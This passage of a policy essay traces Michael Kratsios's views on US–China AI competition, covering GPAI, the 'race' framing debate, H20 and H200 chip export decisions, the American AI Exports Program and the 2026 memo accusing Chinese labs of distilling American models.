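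Yet leading is neither sufficient nor necessary for this kind of influence. American companies led the world in AI in 2019 and still sold surveillance technology abroad, as Feldstein's index showed. The EU had no comparable technology companies, but many governments copied its privacy law. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* doubts that either country can hold a big enough lead to spread its values unchallenged for long, because Chinese laboratories tend to trail American ones by only months.

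Even if America leads in AI, its AI will protect democratic values only if American companies and officials respect them, and critics said this requires enforceable rules. China's government apparently thought the same about its own values, since it wrote them into law instead of trusting companies to adopt them. Brookings listed American agencies that needed new rules or tougher enforcement, including those responsible for medical devices, self-driving cars and hiring software. As an example of existing law falling short, it cited a discrimination rule that the housing department had just finalised. In its view, the rule made it impossible for plaintiffs to prove that an algorithm had discriminated against them.

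Kratsios's "false choice" argument addresses people who think they must give up either AI or their freedom, so it doesn't answer this objection from critics who wanted to keep both by regulating. His remarks at the Hudson Institute are a better reply, because he accepted there that some technologies would need "heavy regulatory scrutiny". The remaining disagreement is about which technologies need it and how much harm regulators should wait to see before imposing it, and the memo favoured waiting.

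Kratsios's comparison with China obscured a larger gap in the principles, which covered only AI outside the federal government. The state was responsible for most of the abuses he condemned in China, so the American document he offered as the alternative did not address the same problem. On 9 January 2020, the day after he spoke at CES, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his driving licence photo to an image of the thief. Trump signed an order on federal agencies' use of AI that December, but it exempted defence and national security systems and did not bind local police. In 2024 Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone. Williams could sue the police and win concessions, which is a real difference from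 Xinjiang, but the limit on police use of the software came from a binding rule.

### Joining the Global Partnership on AI

The administration was just as wary of international bodies. In December 2018 Canada and France had proposed an expert panel on AI, which became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body for AI research and advice. The United States was the only G7 country to hold out, arguing that too much focus on regulation would hamper American innovation.

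The United States reversed its position in May 2020 and decided to join the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). Kratsios told the Associated Press that the Americans had "worked very hard" to make clear that GPAI would not set standards or make policy. The G7's technology ministers agreed on 28 May to launch the partnership, which started work in June with 15 founding members, including India, South Korea and the EU, but not China.

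Kratsios explained the decision in The Wall Street Journal the day before the ministers met. In the excerpt the White House published as *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), he wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was reportedly using AI to find and punish critics of its response to the pandemic. He also accused it of creating "a type of coronavirus social-credit score" by giving people colour codes that determined who could go out. He argued that countries faced a "stark choice" between visions of AI, and that GPAI would help democracies shape the technology around shared values.

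The colour codes were real, but they had little to do with social credit. Phone apps gave people a green, yellow or red code based on factors like their travel and contact with infected people. But Kratsios was right to suspect that officials could abuse them. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned the codes of more than 1,300 people red to stop them from protesting over frozen bank deposits. The authorities later punished five officials for it.

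Another reason he gave the Associated Press for joining was that Chinese companies were trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance at the United Nations. The Financial Times had reported in December 2019 that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing such standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Developing countries often adopt the agency's standards as policy, so a company whose specifications are accepted has an advantage in selling to them.

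This justified worrying about standards, but it was an odd reason to join GPAI, which, at America's insistence, could not write any. To compete with ZTE and Dahua, the United States and its companies had to take part in the bodies that wrote standards. Kratsios's condition made more sense as a way of protecting American companies from regulation. Against China, GPAI could offer democracies a place to work together without it, which had some value after a year in which Washington had mostly lectured its allies about Huawei.

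GPAI remained an advisory body. Its experts worked on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. By 2024 it had 29 members, and that July it merged with the OECD's work on AI. The merged body kept the GPAI name and brought together 44 countries around the OECD's 2019 AI principles. Kratsios now rejects global governance of AI outright.

### The criticism of "race" language

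Some researchers object to describing AI as a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued that this language is dangerous even if no race is under way, because it can make governments feel insecure, discourage them from cooperating and tempt developers to cut corners on safety. If a race does begin, it could lead to conflict, and the winner might gain too much power.

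*Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, had already modeled mathematically how corner-cutting might work. Each team has some capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, because safety slows a team down, and the winner avoids disaster with probability s. Teams accept more danger the more they would hate to see a rival win. If the model is right, telling Americans that a Chinese victory would end their freedom could make them less careful.

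The model is about a race to build extremely powerful AI, which Kratsios was not discussing in 2020. Vought's draft even excluded systems that might match humans across many fields or improve themselves. The criticism has become more relevant now that the leading American companies openly aim to build such systems.

It is less clear that China has had the same aim. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build superintelligence, and warned that Americans could bring about such a race by believing in it. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports his reading, since its main targets are for how widely people and businesses use AI. But countries can compete without having exactly the same aim. China's 2017 plan also aimed for leadership in AI, and Chinese companies now compete with American ones for many of the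 same customers.

Defenders of the language can also say that rivals can still cooperate. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their best answer is that a lead can make it easier to put safety first. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team whose capability exceeds its rival's by more than 1 can choose complete safety and still win. An American government well ahead of China could slow down, test its systems and bargain over limits, while one level or behind might feel it could not.

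I find no fault with that logic, but it supports a different policy from the one Kratsios drew from the race.

A lead in AI improves safety only if the leading country uses some of that lead to take precautions, but Kratsios used the race to argue for fewer precautions. He still makes that argument. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said that focusing AI policy on "safety and speculative risks" holds back competition and protects dominant companies.

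## 2021 to 2026: from excluding Chinese technology to exporting American AI

The Biden administration continued the contest with China while Kratsios was out of government. In October 2022, when he was at Scale AI, it restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the policy a "small yard, high fence", meaning tight controls on a few critical technologies and ordinary trade in the rest. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the administration added the AI diffusion rule, which also capped the number of advanced chips that most other countries could buy. Since a Democratic administration did this without Kratsios, the fact that the contest continued is poor evidence of his influence.

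### The lesson from Huawei

Kratsios's own account of where the idea of exporting American AI came from is better evidence. In July 2025 he spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In CSIS's transcript, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), he traced the idea to his failures in the first Trump term, when he spent "far too much time" urging foreign technology ministers to replace their Huawei equipment. He thought the Western equipment was better, but the ministers didn't want it because the United States could not offer a complete package with financing.

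He told the story again that October in an interview with Statecraft, a newsletter about how government works, with more emphasis on price. No American company made advanced 5G network equipment, so he had to ask ministers to pay more for Nokia or Ericsson equipment while Beijing subsidised Huawei. He concluded that buyers won't necessarily choose the best technology if a cheaper product does much the same job.

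This is the most direct link between his work in 2019 and later policy, though Kratsios drew it himself, in hindsight, while promoting that policy. Others also worked on the policy. In January 2025 Trump ordered Kratsios, White House AI adviser David Sacks and the national security adviser to produce a new AI plan, and Statecraft credits Dean Ball, then on Kratsios's staff, as its lead author.

In Lisbon, Kratsios asked Europeans to give up Huawei for the sake of freedom. Six years later, he recalled the problem as one of price and packaging, which suggests he no longer expected the argument about freedom to persuade ministers who had to work within a budget.

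### Promote and protect

Kratsios (2025) set out the new strategy in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat*, a speech he gave in Austin, Texas, in April. He said the government should promote American technology by funding research, cutting regulation, buying American products, and helping companies export them. He said it should also protect that technology by guarding intellectual property, keeping rivals out of American and allied infrastructure, and enforcing export controls.

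In Austin he called China "both a geopolitical rival and technological competitor" and said that America should stop helping it catch up. He did not mention surveillance, censorship or Xinjiang. He argued almost entirely from the need to keep America's technological lead, whereas in Lisbon he had relied heavily on the argument about values. He also said that Biden's "small yard, high fence" policy had failed because protecting a lead is not enough. That was unfair to Biden, who had also signed the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 to subsidise chip factories in the United States.

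The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, with roughly 90 recommended actions under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The third heading covers both halves of the Austin strategy. The government was to sell the whole American AI stack to friendly countries, deny advanced computing power to adversaries, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and press allies to do the same.

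The same day, Trump signed an order creating the American AI Exports Program. Companies would propose packages of chips, data storage, cloud services, models, security and applications, and the government could support them with loans, guarantees, equity or insurance against political risk. Greg Allen, who interviewed Kratsios at CSIS, asked why American companies needed help when foreign demand was already strong. Kratsios answered that a company's technology chief can play suppliers off against each other, but a minister who wants AI for hospitals or tax offices may not know what to ask for. He also wanted American development lenders, which were used to financing aeroplanes and ports, to learn to finance computing.

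The packages address the version of the Huawei story he told at CSIS, and the loans address the version he told Statecraft. The loans probably matter more, since rich countries can already hire people to assemble a system. Progress was slower than his talk of a race implied. In January 2026 he told a House subcommittee that the formal launch was still some months away (Lima-Strong 2026, *Transcript*).

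### Selling sovereignty

Kratsios took the offer to Asia in August 2025, when he spoke to ministers from Pacific economies in Incheon, South Korea. In his *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (2025), he promised them "AI sovereignty", meaning control over their own data and systems, and warned them against "the European model of fear and overregulation". He did not name China there, or in New Delhi in February 2026, when he offered partners "real AI sovereignty" and announced several additions to the exports programme. One would bring partner countries' own technology companies into the American packages, and another would send Peace Corps volunteers to help install AI in public services.

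He also told the Indian summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. In 2020 he had accepted GPAI on the condition that it set no rules, but he now objected to international efforts even when they were "purely symbolic". He said bureaucrats acting in the name of safety increased the danger of "tyrannical control", a danger he had attributed to authoritarian governments in 2019.

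Kratsios continued to make the values argument. In Incheon he said that American property rights, freedom and even "endless lawsuits" protected foreign customers. This was a better answer to the heckler in Lisbon than the one he gave at the time. The Action Plan also repeats his complaint from 2020 that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It recommends that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested.

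This argument is stronger than the one he made in Lisbon, since a foreigner who asks a Chinese model about Taiwan may get Beijing's answer. But Washington was also setting its own political test. In another of his July orders, Trump told federal agencies not to buy ideologically biased models. When Representative Valerie Foushee asked Kratsios how the administration decided what counted as a truthful output, he referred her to a budget office memo. A rule about what the government buys is much milder than China's rules for every public chatbot, but it makes it harder to take at face value Kratsios's claim in New Delhi that American AI is "without embedded political orthodoxies".

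The promise of sovereignty has a similar weakness, because a government can keep its data at home and still depend on Washington's permission for its next shipment of chips. Kratsios told Statecraft that he saw sovereignty and American dominance "in concert, not in opposition", because a country could run American software on its own soil without sending data abroad. But in the same interview he described the aim as a global ecosystem "reliant on American technology". In Lisbon he had treated such reliance as a threat when the supplier was Chinese. American courts and a free press reduce the danger, but a foreign government that has angered the White House would still have reason to worry.

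### The H20 and the H200

In Austin, Kratsios had called for "strict and simple" export controls. That same month the administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's limits. It allowed the sales again in July. Kratsios told CSIS that the decision was not a "free-for-all", since each sale needed a licence, and that the best chips would stay out of China.

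In December Trump went further and allowed sales of the more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 per cent of the proceeds. According to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*, rules that followed on 13 January 2026 required an American laboratory to test the chips first and limited Nvidia's shipments to China to half the number it sold in the United States.

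Kratsios defended the decision before the House subcommittee the next day. He called the H200 a "suboptimal chip" and said that Nvidia's best line, Blackwell, and its successor, Rubin, still could not be sold to China. He added that exports could not leave American buyers short, and that Chinese companies could not put H200s in data centres abroad to compete with American ones.

Other officials had made a commercial case for selling chips to China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that America should sell enough to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Representative Rich McCormick, a Republican, put the argument to Kratsios more mildly, saying that sales would keep American chips the industry standard.

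Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, testified to another House committee that day. In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, Pottinger (2026) argued that H200s would strengthen China's armed forces and help its companies take customers from American ones. He thought the hope of addicting China to American chips was fantasy. Beijing had just set aside nearly $70 billion more for its chip industry, and a leading figure in that industry had said publicly that China would import technology to catch up.

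David Feith, a former Trump official now at the Hudson Institute, made a related case to the Senate in June. In *AI and the American Dream* (2026), he said the H200 was far beyond anything China could produce at scale. The main problem with Kratsios calling the H200 "suboptimal" is that he was comparing it with Nvidia's newest chips, when what matters for China's progress is how it compares with the chips China would otherwise have.

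Representative Bill Foster, a physicist, asked Kratsios whether China could use H200 chips to design nuclear or biological weapons. Kratsios replied that China already had chips that could do this. Foster answered that "more is better", and he was right, because export controls are meant to limit the quantity of a rival's computing power as well as its quality.

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the administration had used export controls as "a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations with China". The Treasury's 25 per cent share of the sales makes that easier to believe, since taking a share doesn't reduce the security risk.

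Beijing's reaction fitted Pottinger's argument better than Lutnick's. Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents in January that H200s could not enter the country, and Feith said that China had received none by April. He suggested that Beijing might want to push Chinese companies towards Huawei's chips, or that the companies were getting better chips by other routes.

One of those routes may have been open to Chinese companies when Kratsios assured the subcommittee that China could not have Blackwells. In May 2025 the administration stopped enforcing Biden's diffusion rule without replacing it. According to Feith, this seems to have left the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies free to buy servers full of Blackwells in places like Malaysia. The Commerce Department did not issue guidance against such purchases until 31 May 2026.

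Kratsios told CSIS that smuggling got more attention than it deserved, because AI servers weigh tons and inspectors can count them. Feith cites an independent estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

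Kratsios can claim to have been consistent on one narrow point, because he said in Austin that peace depended on keeping "bleeding-edge technology" from China, and the H200 was no longer bleeding-edge. But he also said that America should stop helping a rival catch up, and a system of licences, quotas, laboratory tests and revenue shares is not simple.

The sales are also hard to reconcile with his plan for exports. He told Statecraft that America had a year or two to win foreign markets because China could not make enough chips to sell abroad. If Chinese companies filled their data centres with H200s, Huawei would have more chips to sell abroad, and the ban on using H200s overseas wouldn't prevent that.

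Trump made the decision and the Commerce Department wrote the rules, so Kratsios was explaining a policy that other people controlled, as he had in 2019. He did not mention surveillance, although the first Trump administration had blacklisted Chinese companies over abuses in Xinjiang. In this dispute, the administration's critics made the argument about values. Feith asked whether AI would serve governments that restrain their own power or governments that concentrate it.

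### The distillation memorandum

Kratsios took a harder line in a memorandum to federal agencies on 23 April 2026. He accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, he promised that the government would share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate, work with them on better defences, and "explore a range of measures" to hold the foreign actors accountable.

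The memo names no company, as Defense One (2026) noted, but in February Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI had made similar allegations against DeepSeek.

China's foreign ministry called the American claims groundless and a smear on the country's AI industry, according to O'Brien (2026) in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. Commentators at Fudan University in Shanghai saw the memo as the start of a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's open models.

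The companies' evidence makes the accusation credible, but nobody has shown publicly how much any Chinese laboratory has gained from distillation. Kratsios wrote that distilled models could appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, but also that their makers should have "little confidence" in them. Both can be true if the models do well on tests and fail elsewhere, though a customer may accept that if the price is low enough. He also kept part of the values argument. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports his warning that distillation can remove safeguards that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

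The day before the memo came out, a House committee unanimously backed a bill allowing sanctions, and the day after, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other countries. But the government did little to punish anyone in the months that followed. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a panel of officials had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but that the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing. In October, Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the administration had still not listed any Chinese model developer over distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile strengthened its own defences.

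The Commerce Department acted in November, though on computing power. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported a new rule that month. The restrictions limit Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Feith had complained in June that these companies could rent American chips overseas without moving them across a border.

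The restrictions and the American companies' defences were already delaying Chinese models, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expected to need a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. This supports Kratsios's remarks in Austin better than his defence of the H200. If losing access to American chips slows Chinese developers this much, selling them more chips would help them catch up.

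### How far ahead is America?

In his Senate testimony of September 2025, *AI've Got a Plan*, Kratsios said that the United States had a "comfortable lead" in AI in 2020 and that the gap had begun to close significantly by 2024. The comparison favors Trump, because 2020 was the last full year of his first term and 2024 was the last full year of Biden's. In January 2026 he told the House that America had a "very obvious lead" in chips, models and applications.

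Others thought the lead in models was much smaller. In April, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI judged that the performance gap between the two countries' top models had "effectively closed". In June, Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, put the American lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and claimed it was comparable to the best American models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire thought it was probably the most capable Chinese model and the best anywhere with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run it.

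The American lead in chips is much larger. Feith said Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. By July, Kratsios sounded less sure of American dominance. "The United States no longer stands alone as an industrial and scientific superpower," he told Congress, according to *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026), a report by ChinaTechNews.com.

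A small American lead in models may not be enough to keep customers, even in the United States. O'Brien reported that by April 2026 Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, had acknowledged basing its latest product on an open model from Moonshot. At the January hearing that Lima-Strong recorded, Representative Sheri Biggs had told Kratsios that China was starting to take the lead in open-weight AI, with more than a dozen models on the market. She said this gave China an advantage with countries and companies that prefer to customise a model and run it themselves.

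Kratsios replied that China gave its models away because it was behind and wanted as many users as possible for a "suboptimal model", though he also wanted American companies to offer open models. But customers may settle for a model that isn't the best. By his account, foreign ministers had once done the same with Huawei's equipment.
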